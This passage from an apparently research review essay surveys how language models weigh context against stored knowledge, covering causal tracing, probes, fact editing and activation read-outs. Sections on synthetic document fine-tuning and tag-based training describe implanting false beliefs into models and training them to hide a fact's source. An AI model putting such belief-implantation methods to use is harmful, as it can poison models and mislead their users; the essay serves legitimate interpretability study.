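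To compare the computation behind the two kinds of answer, the researchers used a form of causal tracing. They first ran a prompt normally and recorded every activation. Next they replaced the subject's tokens with meaningless ones, which changed the probability of the model's answer. In a third run, they kept the meaningless tokens but restored the recorded activations at one position. If *P* is the original probability, $P_*$ the probability without the subject and $P_r$ the probability after the restoration, the effect of that position is

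$$E = \frac{P_r - P_*}{P - P_*}$$

For example, if removing the subject lowers the probability from 60 to 10 per cent and restoring one position brings it back to 35 per cent, that position's effect is one half.

In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, feed-forward networks at the last token of the subject had a large effect on ungrounded answers, which fits other evidence that models retrieve stored facts there. No single component had a comparable effect on grounded answers, so Monea and colleagues conclude that grounding is more distributed than recall. A classifier using 18 measurements from tracing GPT-2 XL separated grounded from ungrounded answers with 92.8 per cent accuracy.

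But the method may be biased towards this conclusion. It always removes the subject, where recall begins, whereas a grounded answer depends on a word elsewhere in the paragraph. Removing that word instead might show more clearly where grounding happens. The two groups of answers also come from different facts. If ungrounded answers tend to concern better-known subjects, some of the difference may come from how strongly the model stored the fact rather than from how it used the paragraph.

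### Do probes detect the source or the contradiction?

Causal tracing requires many runs of the model for each prompt, whereas a probe needs only the activations from one run. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2024) trained linear probes to predict whether a model would give the answer stated in the prompt or the one it had stored.

The researchers first asked each model for an attribute and treated its reply as parametric knowledge, whether or not it was true. They then stated an alternative to which the model assigned a very low probability, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan", and asked again. They discarded replies that matched neither answer and balanced the numbers matching each, so that guessing would score 50 per cent. For each test, they held out one group of relations, such as religion or media, and trained the probe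 on the rest.

Probes were most accurate on the words for the relation in the final query, such as "is a citizen of", where they were right about 80 per cent of the time from the middle layers onwards. Probes on the first token of the prompt, which comes before the false attribute, stayed near chance in three of the four models and did only slightly better in Pythia-1.4B.

Every prompt contains a contradiction, so its presence alone can't explain this result. The probe must be detecting something that differs between prompts where the model answers from the context and prompts where it answers from memory. That difference could be the source of the answer, or it could be how much the model learned about the subject in training. Tighidet and colleagues found that subjects were more common in a large training corpus when the model gave the stored answer. The first-token control doesn't fully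 rule out this explanation, because the first token may be only "Elvis", before the model has processed the full name.

Other kinds of item would help to decide what the probe detects.

| Item | Source of the answer | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, model gives the stated answer | Context | Yes |
| Counterfactual, model gives the stored answer | Weights | Yes |
| Novel-entity, model gives the stated answer | Context | No |
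| Known entity, question without context | Weights | No |
| Supported | Either or both | No |

A probe for the source of an answer should group the novel-entity items with the counterfactual items answered from context, and the questions without context with the counterfactual items answered from memory. A probe for contradiction should separate the counterfactual items, in the first two rows, from the rest. Tighidet and colleagues train their probe only on the first two rows and leave contexts that agree with the model's knowledge, or are unrelated to it, for future work. Their probe therefore predicts whether the model will answer from context or memory when the two conflict. It is unknown whether the probe would recognise the source of an answer when there is no conflict.

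*That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase "knowledge conflict detection" for a similar probe, but its labels also record which source the answer came from after a contradiction, not whether a contradiction occurred. The paper tested three sizes of Llama 3 on questions about capitals and Olympic winners, and on programming tasks where the prompt said, for example, that a familiar function was deprecated.

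The probes worked well on the type of task they were trained on, but those trained on questions and tested on programming mostly scored near 50 per cent, with a peak of 80.65 per cent in the later layers of the largest model. That peak is the best result from many layers, so it overstates how well a probe on a layer chosen in advance would do. If the probes detected a general signal for the source of an answer, they should have transferred more reliably.

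### How strongly does memory resist context?

Two studies from 2026 measured how often newer models keep the stored answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports tests of five models on 450 questions from PopQA, a dataset with entities of varying popularity. In one condition, a false sentence came just before the question. In another, the model answered the question and then saw the false sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed. A third condition used 100 of the questions and instructed the model to use its own knowledge and ignore the document. The table shows how often each model gave the stated answer.

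| Model | False sentence only, famous facts | After its own answer, obscure facts | After its own answer, famous facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

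All five models gave the document's answer essentially every time when the instruction told them to use only the document. The wording of the task therefore mattered more than the popularity of the fact. Following the context almost every time does not mean that a model's stored answer was missing or weak. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 almost always followed a lone false sentence, but rarely did so when told to rely on their own knowledge.

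Some of these rates are hard to interpret. Without any context, the models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly, so many of the false sentences contradicted a wrong belief or a guess. DeepSeek V3 gave neither answer in 25.5 per cent of the cases where it had already answered, so memory does not fully explain its low rates there. Some false answers were absurd, such as that an Assyrian king was the father of the American politician Rand Paul, and Llama 4 Maverick may have rejected them for that reason.

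In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated Yu and colleagues' capitals experiment on 31 open-weight models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, and added five other relations. On average, the models gave the stored answer 58 per cent of the time for official languages, 30 per cent for capitals, 22 per cent for athletes' sports, 18 per cent for book authors, and 7 per cent for both company founders and company headquarters. Larger models generally gave the stored answer more often, though this varied between families.

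Some of the low rates reflect missing knowledge. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models named none of the books' authors correctly even without a false sentence. For languages and capitals, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85 per cent or more of the facts, so the false sentences there mostly contradicted facts the models had learned.

Later training had inconsistent effects. Compared with the base models, the post-trained versions of Qwen3 gave the stored answer 12.7 percentage points less often. The instruction-tuned versions of Ministral-3 gave it 20.9 points more often, while the reasoning versions gave it 5.0 points less often.

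Small changes to the prompt had even larger effects. After a false statement about a capital, Qwen3-14B never gave the stored answer to a plain question, but it did so 95 per cent of the time when the prompt ended instead with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". A fluent passage supporting the false answer made that answer more likely in all 31 models. Inserting 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate of false answers in Pythia-2.8B from 29 to 93 per cent, but lowered it in many other models, by up to 38.8 points.

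Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model. This limits what the studies of heads and probes can show, because most of them used one or two formats. A head that appears to control the conflict after a plain question may matter much less after "Of course".

### What changes when the entity is invented?

The model has no stored answer about an invented entity such as the Zogloxians for an attention head to retrieve or suppress, so it only has to copy the attribute from the statement to the answer.

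Copying is enough for this. If *B* followed *A* earlier in the text, an induction head makes *B* more likely after another *A*. *Slot Machines* (2026) investigates a similar mechanism for whole entities. After a model reads "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the activations for "Bob" contain information about the previous entity, Alice, which the model could later use to work out who came after her. Keeping track of which things belong together is called binding.

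A single novel-entity fact doesn't test binding, because the model can repeat the only cause in the text without linking it to the Zogloxians. Two facts can test it, as in "Vask Orrin lives in Riga. Plim Dorveth lives in Lima. Vask Orrin lives in". A researcher can compare the logits of Riga and Lima. Both cities occur in the text and neither is a stored answer, so if the order of the facts varies between items, the difference shows whether the model linked the right city to the right person.

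This changes the meaning of Δ, which compares the text with the model's memory in a counterfactual item but compares two parts of the text in the two-person item. A head with a Δ of 1 in both cases may be performing quite different functions.

### What each design can suggest wrongly

Counterfactual items can make the way a model settles a conflict look like the way it ordinarily reads. Suppose switching off a head makes a model give the stated answer less often. The head may carry information from the text, or it may hold back the stored answer and have no role when the text is true. Most documents don't contradict what a model knows, so a mechanism that operates only under contradiction would have little to do with how the model reads them. Jin and colleagues' two-sentence experiment suggests that this difference matters, since the model stopped recalling the true answer once it could copy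 it from the text.

With novel-entity items, researchers may mistake copying for understanding. Fouilhé and colleagues tested a related case by changing "is London" to "is not London" in their false statements about capitals. Pythia-160M still answered with the stated city about as often, so it was apparently repeating the city regardless of what the sentence said. In Pythia-12B, the rate fell by 42 percentage points. An invented name removes the competing stored fact, but the model can still answer by copying. A head that matters for answering the un-negated Zogloxian question may therefore only repeat a word, and the researcher should check whether its effect changes when the statement is negated.

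Running the two kinds of item through the same internal analysis in one model would help with both problems, but none of these studies did so, and no other published study seems to have. *MemoReason* tests how conflict and the familiarity of the entities affect reasoning, but only by measuring the models' answers.

The closest study of model internals is *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which applies the same analysis of heads to synthetic biographies and to real facts. Both conflicting answers are in the weights, however, so the conflict isn't between memory and text. The researchers looked for heads that were important in at least half of 1,000 conflicts, but intervening on them had only a modest effect, especially for the real facts. They conclude that a universal circuit for handling conflicts is unlikely.

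A combined study could take the heads that matter for counterfactual items and switch them off while the model reads about invented entities. Heads that matter in both cases would be good candidates for reading or copying. Heads that matter only for the counterfactual items might help settle the conflict, or they might respond to the familiar name. Supported items would help distinguish these possibilities, because they contain the same familiar names without a contradiction. The copy-suppressing heads of Campregher and colleagues are an obvious first test. If these heads reduce repetition whether or not the text is true, strengthening them should also make a model less likely to repeat what it has just read about the Zogloxians.

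## What changes when the fact is trained into the weights?

When a fact is trained into the weights, the model can no longer answer by copying it from the prompt. But the training can also change the model's other knowledge, and this effect may differ between facts that contradict its prior knowledge and facts about invented entities.

### Edits, statements and synthetic documents

Direct editing calculates a change to a few weight matrices. ROME, the method Meng and colleagues introduced together with CounterFact, treats a feed-forward matrix *W* as a table. It turns a key *k*, computed at the last token of the subject's name, into a value that carries the object. To replace that value with *v\**, ROME sets

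$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,c^\top}{c^\top k}$$

After the edit, the weights map the edited subject's key $k$ to the new value $v^*$, so $W'k = v^*$. For another subject with key $k'$, the output changes in proportion to $c^\top k'$, and ROME sets $c$ to keep these changes small on average. MEMIT extends the method to many facts at once.

Fine-tuning on statements is simpler, but the result depends on how varied the statements are. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on invented facts, such as that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They either repeated the same sentence in two formats or used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences. A strict score required the right conclusion, while a lenient one also accepted a restatement of the fact. The lenient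 score was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the strict one after training on the repeated sentence, but only 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples. A model trained on the repeated sentence could often recite it without working out that a container made of Zorvathine would melt if it held liquid nitrogen.

The example also shows that an invented name does not remove every conflict. The model has no stored facts about Zorvathine, but it has learned that metals melt when heated.

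The third method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model on thousands of texts that treat the fact as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) first wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact holds. A language model then generated a list of document types, such as news articles and textbooks, and wrote and revised the documents. For each fact, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. The model's answers usually began to follow the implanted fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but more documents helped when the fact contradicted basic knowledge.

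### Updates that contradict earlier facts

Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, compared how adding new facts and contradicting learned ones affect unrelated knowledge. They trained GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on 2,000 facts from CounterFact, then measured how many the models retained after further training. In one condition, they trained the models on 1,000 new facts that contradicted none of the first 2,000. In the other, they trained them on 1,000 new facts and then on 1,000 statements contradicting those new facts. The contradictions were unrelated to the original 2,000 facts.

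After the non-contradicting update, GPT-2 small retained about 93 per cent of the old facts. The figure rose above 98 per cent when the researchers changed only "plastic" neurons, the ones with the smallest gradients in earlier training. GPT-2 XL retained even more, but 2,000 facts are a much smaller share of the knowledge stored in that model, so the test could easily miss damage elsewhere.

The contradicting updates were far more destructive. The table shows the percentage of old facts GPT-2 small kept, then the percentage of contradicting facts it learned. "Candidate" neurons are those with the largest gradients for the new statements.

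| Method | 10 contradictions | 100 contradictions | 1,000 contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 10.7 / 100 | 23.8 / 99.8 | 18.2 / 99.1 |
| 8,000 candidate neurons | 59.6 / 98.8 | 54.2 / 96.9 | 19.9 / 99.6 |
| 8,000 plastic neurons | 90.9 / 2.0 | 43.3 / 5.9 | 21.8 / 28.3 |
| ROME | 89.1 / 24.0 | 43.1 / 30.0 | 15.2 / 16.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 / 0.0 | 97.6 / 0.4 | 60.5 / 19.8 |

Retention was high with MEMIT on 10 or 100 facts, but that is not a success because the model learned almost nothing. Forgetting also doesn't depend only on how much the model learns. When only plastic neurons were updated on 1,000 contradictions, the model lost nearly four-fifths of the old facts and learned little more than a quarter of the new ones. GPT-2 XL also lost many old facts even when it failed to learn the contradictions, and GPT-J showed the same general pattern.

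With full fine-tuning, the models eventually learned nearly all the contradicting facts, but they needed twice as many epochs, or passes through the data, as they did for non-contradicting ones. Under fixed settings with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, they learned fewer of the contradictions. Researchers who give both kinds of fact the same amount of training can therefore mistake slower learning for an inability to learn. The models also learned the training sentence more easily than the fact it stated. After full fine-tuning on 1,000 contradictions, GPT-2 small gave the new answer to only 44 per cent of the rephrased prompts.

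Clemente and colleagues conclude that contradiction itself is destructive, but their design doesn't rule out other causes. The contradictions came in an extra round of training, so the fairest comparison would be a third round of facts that contradict nothing. They tested sets of 10 and 100 facts only when the facts were contradictions. Training a model on 10 sentences until it has learned them is very repetitive and might damage other knowledge even if the sentences were about invented people. The models had also only just learned the contradicted facts in fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to facts learned in pretraining.

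The researchers also trained classifiers to sort statements as familiar, contradicting or novel, using summaries of a model's activations and gradients. The best classifier reached 94.7 per cent accuracy on pretrained GPT-2 small and 99.5 per cent on a fine-tuned version. The researchers suggest using such a classifier to catch contradicting statements before a model is trained on them. But the novel statements mentioned invented names such as the Floating Academia of Zephyria, so the classifier may have recognised some of them by their unusual words.

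### Forgetting without contradiction

New facts can also displace old ones they do not contradict. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on twenty different facts, one after another, then tested it on the first nineteen. The model answered 1 per cent of the questions correctly when each fact had been taught as a repeated sentence, and 46 per cent when each had been taught through varied examples.

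In a second experiment, they trained the model on one fact and then on ten others, testing the effect of varied examples at each stage separately. Using varied examples for the ten later facts raised retention of the first by 37.6 points, while using them for the first fact had no clear effect. A lack of variety in the later training can therefore cause large losses on its own, so it is a serious alternative explanation for the damage attributed to the 10 contradictions.

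*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes a test for whether fine-tuning makes a model forget facts from pretraining. The test uses three groups of facts: known facts included in the fine-tuning data, unknown facts also included, and known facts held out. Accuracy on the first group shows whether the model has learned the task, and accuracy on the second shows whether it has learned new facts. A drop in accuracy on the third group is forgetting, which the paper treats as a cause of hallucination. Facts about invented people belong in the second group, so the test can measure how much a model forgets when it learns them.

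Accuracy can drop even when the weights still hold the fact. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose facts overlapped with those in B but not A. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined. When the new facts overlapped with both sets, recall declined slowly without collapsing.

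They explain the collapse with a simplified model in which the keys of different subjects share a common part of strength α. If $h_a$ is the activation for an old fact and $\bar\delta$ is the average error gradient for the new facts, early training changes the activation at approximately the rate

$$\dot h_a = -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

All the old activations therefore move in the same direction, towards the region of the new answers. This shift hides the facts in A but preserves most of the differences between them. Normalisation, which fixes the length of each activation, reverses much of the shift once the model has learned the new facts individually.

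A pretrained language model recovered old facts only when the new subjects gave no clue to their answers. Name associations may therefore affect what a model forgets as well as what it can guess. Giving every invented person an attribute from the same narrow group may also cause a collapse unrelated to contradiction.

The results of O'Neill and colleagues also suggest that some forgotten facts leave a trace. In 54 cases from the repeated-sentence runs, the model failed every question about an earlier fact. In these cases, the sentence stating the fact still kept a median of 69 per cent of the log-probability it had gained in training. Damage from a contradicting update is therefore weak evidence of a limit on learning, unless researchers also vary the amount and form of the training and check whether the old facts can be recovered.

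### Why related facts do not follow

A person who learned that Rome was now in France would expect the Colosseum to be in France too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such further changes ripple effects. An edit's severity is the number of facts it should change, and it tends to be higher for popular entities.

"Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models" tested whether edited models drew logical consequences from the new fact, combined it with other facts, applied it to other names for the same subject, and preserved facts that should not change. The scores covered only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. ROME, MEMIT and a third method, MEND, had average scores between 38 and 66 per cent in models such as GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 7B. On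 questions about logical consequences, ROME scored 53.8 per cent in GPT-J for randomly chosen facts but only 5.5 per cent for facts about popular entities.

The equation for ROME may explain why. It changes the output for the key of "Rome" and leaves the outputs for other keys almost unchanged. This protects unrelated facts, but it also leaves the Colosseum's location the same, because the key of "Colosseum" is different from that of "Rome". The calculation does not distinguish facts that should change from facts that should not.

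In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, the model gave the original answer in only 20.5 per cent of cases, abstained in 45 per cent, and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in the rest. Putting the new fact in the prompt after "Imagine that" scored 29 points higher than ROME on average in LLaMA. These models and methods are old, but Slocum and colleagues found that a newer editing method, AlphaEdit, also failed to make models use an implanted fact in related tasks.

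A model has few earlier facts to revise when it learns about an invented entity. If a researcher trains a model to place the invented city of Brennmark in Norway, the model has no earlier information about the city's language or currency. It can infer that the residents probably speak Norwegian by combining the new fact with what it has already learned about Norway. Asking which language they speak therefore tests whether the model can make inferences, but not whether it can revise what it learned earlier.

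Cohen and colleagues distinguish modifying a known fact from injecting a new one, but new facts often concern established subjects. The subjects of their recently added facts averaged 32 Wikidata entries, compared with 13 for the subjects of randomly chosen facts. So a new fact about a known person can have many consequences, even if it doesn't replace an old one.

### What a test of belief measures

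Slocum and colleagues say a model believes an implanted fact to the extent that it treats the fact like knowledge from ordinary training. The model should use the fact in related tasks, stand by it when challenged, and represent it internally like a true statement. They tested 24 false facts in four categories.

| Category | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
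| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

Prompted models often used the false fact but tended to abandon it when challenged. Models trained on synthetic documents gave more stable answers. One model, trained on documents that put the normal baking temperature for cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, used that temperature in tasks such as writing code for an oven. In most categories, the models kept to the implanted fact even after being told that their fine-tuning had included something false.

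Egregious facts were less stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. If the test had contained only physics problems, the model would have appeared to believe the law. A comparable test with an invented entity could not produce the same inconsistency, because the model would have no earlier version of the fact.

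The facts dated after the cutoff are a useful intermediate case because they concern known entities but contradict no training data. They were easy to implant, partly because many already seemed likely. The researchers chose surprising real events and implanted versions in which those events did not happen, so the model often gave the implanted answer even before it was trained on it.

Across all 24 facts, the probability the original model gave the false option predicted how well the implant would work, with an r² of nearly 0.6 for most measures. Facts about invented entities should therefore often be easy to implant. Successfully teaching a model that the invented city of Brennmark is in Norway is little evidence that the same training could make it place Rome in France. If the model keeps to the Brennmark fact when challenged, the reason may be that it has no competing answer.

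Tests of consequences need a similar check. Using more varied documents hardly changed answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on indirect ones. However, the initial description of the world includes implications, such as whether a different law of gravity changes the length of the year. A correct answer about a consequence may therefore come from a training document that stated it rather than from any revision by the model. To test revision, the researcher would have to keep some consequences out of the documents and ask about those.

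The internal results followed the same order of plausibility. In a model with twenty false and twenty true implanted facts, a probe designed to separate false statements from true ones missed all the false facts dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it, but identified most of the less plausible false facts.

### Believing a fact in the prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning normally requires a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would treat any fact inside a special tag as its own knowledge. They preceded each training document with a tag containing the fact that the document assumed. At test time, they put an unseen fact in the tag and asked questions. Their belief rate counts only responses that follow the fact without citing the prompt as its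 source.

On simple questions, the belief rate of Qwen3-8B rose from 9 per cent before training to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. After training on 1,000 or more facts, the larger Qwen3.6-27B followed the fact in about 90 per cent of cases. It followed the fact without mentioning the prompt in at most 20 per cent of cases. Whether it believed the facts therefore depends almost entirely on how one counts the answers that mention the prompt.

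On facts dated after the cutoff, the tagged model fell short of models trained separately on each fact in every evaluation, even though these facts should be the easiest because there is no earlier knowledge to overcome. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model attributes these facts to the prompt because it has no other knowledge of the events. That attribution is correct, but the belief rate counts it as a failure. A low belief rate can therefore mean that the model has identified a fact's source or, for counterfactual facts, that it rejected the fact.

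A further stage of training rewarded the model for following false facts without naming the prompt. This raised the belief rate, but it may only have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt. The researchers therefore looked for signs of disbelief inside the model with a Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into the words it is likely to promote in the output. They counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" among the top ten at each layer. Just after the tag, the average count in the original model was 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. After the document training, the averages were 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones.

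This is consistent with the model believing the false fact, but the training also made it less likely to register false statements in general. For a separate set of untagged false statements in the system prompt, the count fell from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. Some of the apparent belief may therefore be due to this general change. In conversations that challenged the false fact twice, the original model kept to it 0.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent after the document training and 55 per cent after the extra stage.

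### When invented things start to seem real

Training a model on false facts can also change how it classifies entities that never appeared in the training documents. Nutter and colleagues call this reality drift and measure it by repeating their "real or fictional" question after the training. Their test set includes real entities such as penicillin, well-known fictional ones such as the Millennium Falcon, and made-up ones such as Orrenhaus Labs.

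They found that the drift depends on when the training takes place. Developers first pretrain a model on general text and then post-train it to follow instructions. Researchers usually apply synthetic documents to the post-trained model. Nutter and colleagues instead train on the pretrained version, save the change in the weights, and add it to the post-trained version. They call this grafting:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{post}} + \Delta$$

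Here θ is a model's weights and Δ is the saved change. Sutradhar and Roger asked the same question about 24 invented and 24 famous fictional entities, each paired with a real one of the same type. The table combines the two studies. Each figure is the average probability of "real" for real entities minus the average for the others, in percentage points, so a lower figure means the model separates them less well.

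| Model and training | Real minus invented: before | After | Real minus famous fictional: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one false fact per model | 93.8 | 62.0 | 99.2 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, facts in a tag | 93.8 | 84.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, documents about AI behaviour | 87.4 | 31.4 | 84.8 | 38.6 |
| The same, grafted | 87.4 | 69.7 | 84.8 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, documents about AI behaviour | 78.0 | 22.6 | 86.5 | 50.3 |
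| The same, grafted | 78.0 | 66.1 | 86.5 | 81.2 |

The models with one false fact still classified real entities as real, but the average probability they gave to "real" for invented entities rose from 0.8 to 34.3 per cent. In Qwen3-14B, ordinary training on the behaviour documents raised the model's probability that Harry Potter is real from 1 to 55 per cent, compared with 25 per cent after grafting.

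Grafting could look less harmful only because it has a weaker effect, so Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on five false claims and compared the grafted model with an earlier stage of ordinary training at which belief in the claims was about as strong. The separation between real and made-up entities was 87.3 points before training, 80.5 in the grafted model and 60.3 in the ordinarily trained one. The drift is therefore not a necessary result of learning the claims. When the researchers included the behaviour documents in training before post-training, the model accepted the entities in those documents as real, but its probability for other made-up entities was only 5 points higher than in a control model.

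The direction of the change depends partly on how it is measured. In Qwen3-14B's answers, the made-up entities became more real. In linear probes of its activations, the gap between real and made-up entities narrowed mainly because the real ones looked less real.

Either kind of drift can weaken invented entities as a control. A model that describes an invented company as real, when its training never mentioned that company, may have lost some of its ability to tell real names from invented ones. Researchers who train personas into a target model should therefore also test the model, before and after training, on invented people whom the training never mentions.

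## Which design shows that an activation read-out reports the target model's own knowledge?

If a fact is trained into the target model's weights and left out of the prompt, the target can't copy it from the prompt, but a verbalizer can still guess it. A verbalizer that receives activations for "Eiffel Tower" and answers "Paris" may have found the location in the activations, or it may have recovered only the name and taken "Paris" from its own weights. The answer is privileged information about the target only in the first case.

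### How verbalizers receive activations

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, needs no training when the verbalizer is a copy of the target. The researcher saves the activation of one token and inserts it into a second prompt, such as "The country of origin for x", which the verbalizer continues. Li and colleagues inserted the activation at each layer of the verbalizer in turn and counted the result as correct if any output contained the right answer.

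Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) fine-tunes the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. It inserts the activations of all the prompt's tokens at once and produces a single answer. The training questions come from LatentQA, a dataset of questions about the instructions a model has received, such as what tone the assistant will use.

Karvonen and colleagues broadened this training for activation oracles. They combined 64,000 LatentQA examples with 336,000 yes-or-no questions about texts and 600,000 tasks in which the oracle predicts the words just before or after the tokens whose activations it receives. The prediction tasks give the oracle a lot of practice at recovering nearby text.

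### Why familiar facts are a poor test

Earlier studies tested verbalizers on well-known facts, such as the currency of the United States. Li and colleagues repeated these tests with a text-only baseline, in which the same language model reads the target prompt and the question but receives no activations. Averaged over six relations, LIT and the baseline both scored 64 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B, while Patchscopes scored 38 per cent. With Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 68 per cent, LIT 61 per cent and Patchscopes 27 per cent.

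These results show that the test can't establish whether LIT used the activations, much as a supported item can't distinguish reading from recall.

The researchers also trained a separate model to reconstruct the target prompt from its activations. The model reproduced the text almost word for word when it had the activations of every token. With only one activation, it usually kept the structure but changed the names, so that "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". A language model that read only the full reconstructions answered about as well as LIT on most relations, scoring 82 per cent on currencies compared with 79 for LIT. A verbalizer could therefore do well on this test by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge.

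### PersonaQA

For PersonaQA, Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the researchers fine-tuned only the target on these 36,000 texts. They then collected activations while the target read only "My name is" and the person's name.

In the plausible version of the dataset, Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, as his name suggests. In the shuffled version, he comes from France. The fantasy version has only made-up names and attributes, such as Gravos Brixuna from Veloria. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in per cent.

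| Version | Method | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Text only | 36 | 13 | 0 | 9 | 22 | 11 |
| Plausible | Patchscopes | 17 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 40 | 42 |
| Plausible | LIT | 72 | 19 | 1 | 33 | 29 | 42 |
| Shuffled | Text only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Shuffled | Patchscopes | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 24 | 27 |
| Shuffled | LIT | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
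| Fantasy | All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the plausible version, LIT named twice as many countries correctly as the text-only baseline. The gap was even larger with Ministral, where LIT named the right country for everyone and the baseline for only 3 per cent. After shuffling, LIT's score fell to 1 per cent, so its earlier success must have come mostly from the names. A study that used only the plausible version might have concluded that LIT worked.

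The baseline was low because Ministral's replies were often refusals or began with conversational text, and only the first 20 tokens of a reply counted. LIT had learned to answer briefly. A text-only baseline can therefore make a verbalizer look better than it is, unless both have learned the same answer format.

The shuffled version contradicts name associations, not facts about famous people. The target has learned that Mohammad Aziz comes from France, but the verbalizer has no stored fact about him, so if it answered "Pakistan" it would only be guessing from his name. To test the stronger conflict with a stored fact, a researcher could train the target to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and use a verbalizer that has learned it is in Paris. The verbalizer's own answer would be harder to override, but the target might also represent the tower's new location more clearly than it represents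 a stranger's country. PersonaQA can't show which effect would be larger.

### Scoring one target against another's facts

If the verbalizer's answers don't depend on what the target has learned, they should match the original attributes even when the target has learned the shuffled ones. To test this, Li and colleagues had LIT read the activations of the target trained on shuffled attributes and scored its answers against the original countries. The answers matched 94 per cent of the time.

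They also made the opposite swap. Comparing the four combinations shows how much the target's training affected the answers. The averages in the table cover all six attributes.

| Facts the target learned | Facts used for scoring | LIT, country | LIT, average | Patchscopes, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 72% | 32.7% | 22.7% |
| Shuffled | Original | 94% | 40.2% | 23.7% |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 3% | 3.5% | 11.8% |
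| Original | Shuffled | 3% | 4.0% | 11.2% |

Let $a_{T,L}$ be the accuracy when the activations come from target *T* and the correct answers from set *L*, with 1 for original and 2 for shuffled. The average advantage of using the target that learned the scored facts is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a_{1,1} - a_{2,1}) + (a_{2,2} - a_{1,2})\right]$$

Each bracket compares two targets on the same names and answers. Name associations and common answers help both targets equally, so they should cancel out. A perfect read-out would have a *D* close to 100 points. For LIT, *D* is −11 points on country and −4 on average, and for Patchscopes the average is −0.2. The negative values probably reflect accidental differences between the two fine-tuned targets. Neither method showed any sign of reporting the facts the targets had learned.

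Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizers relied too much on their own knowledge. The results fit this explanation, but the target is also a Llama model and probably associates the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan too. That association may remain in its activations after fine-tuning. If LIT's answer came from those activations, it reflected something about the target, though not the fact the target had learned in fine-tuning.

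A verbalizer with different name associations could help separate these explanations. But when the researchers trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, LIT scored between 0 and 20 per cent even on familiar facts, so this control isn't yet practical.

### Repeated guesses without activations

Patchscopes scored 24 per cent on shuffled sports and 27 per cent on shuffled board games, significantly better than the text-only baseline. But it had one attempt for each of the verbalizer's 32 layers and needed only one correct output. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of containing the right answer, the chance of at least one success is

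$$1 - (1-p)^{32}$$

A guess that is right only 1 per cent of the time would therefore score about 27.5 per cent.

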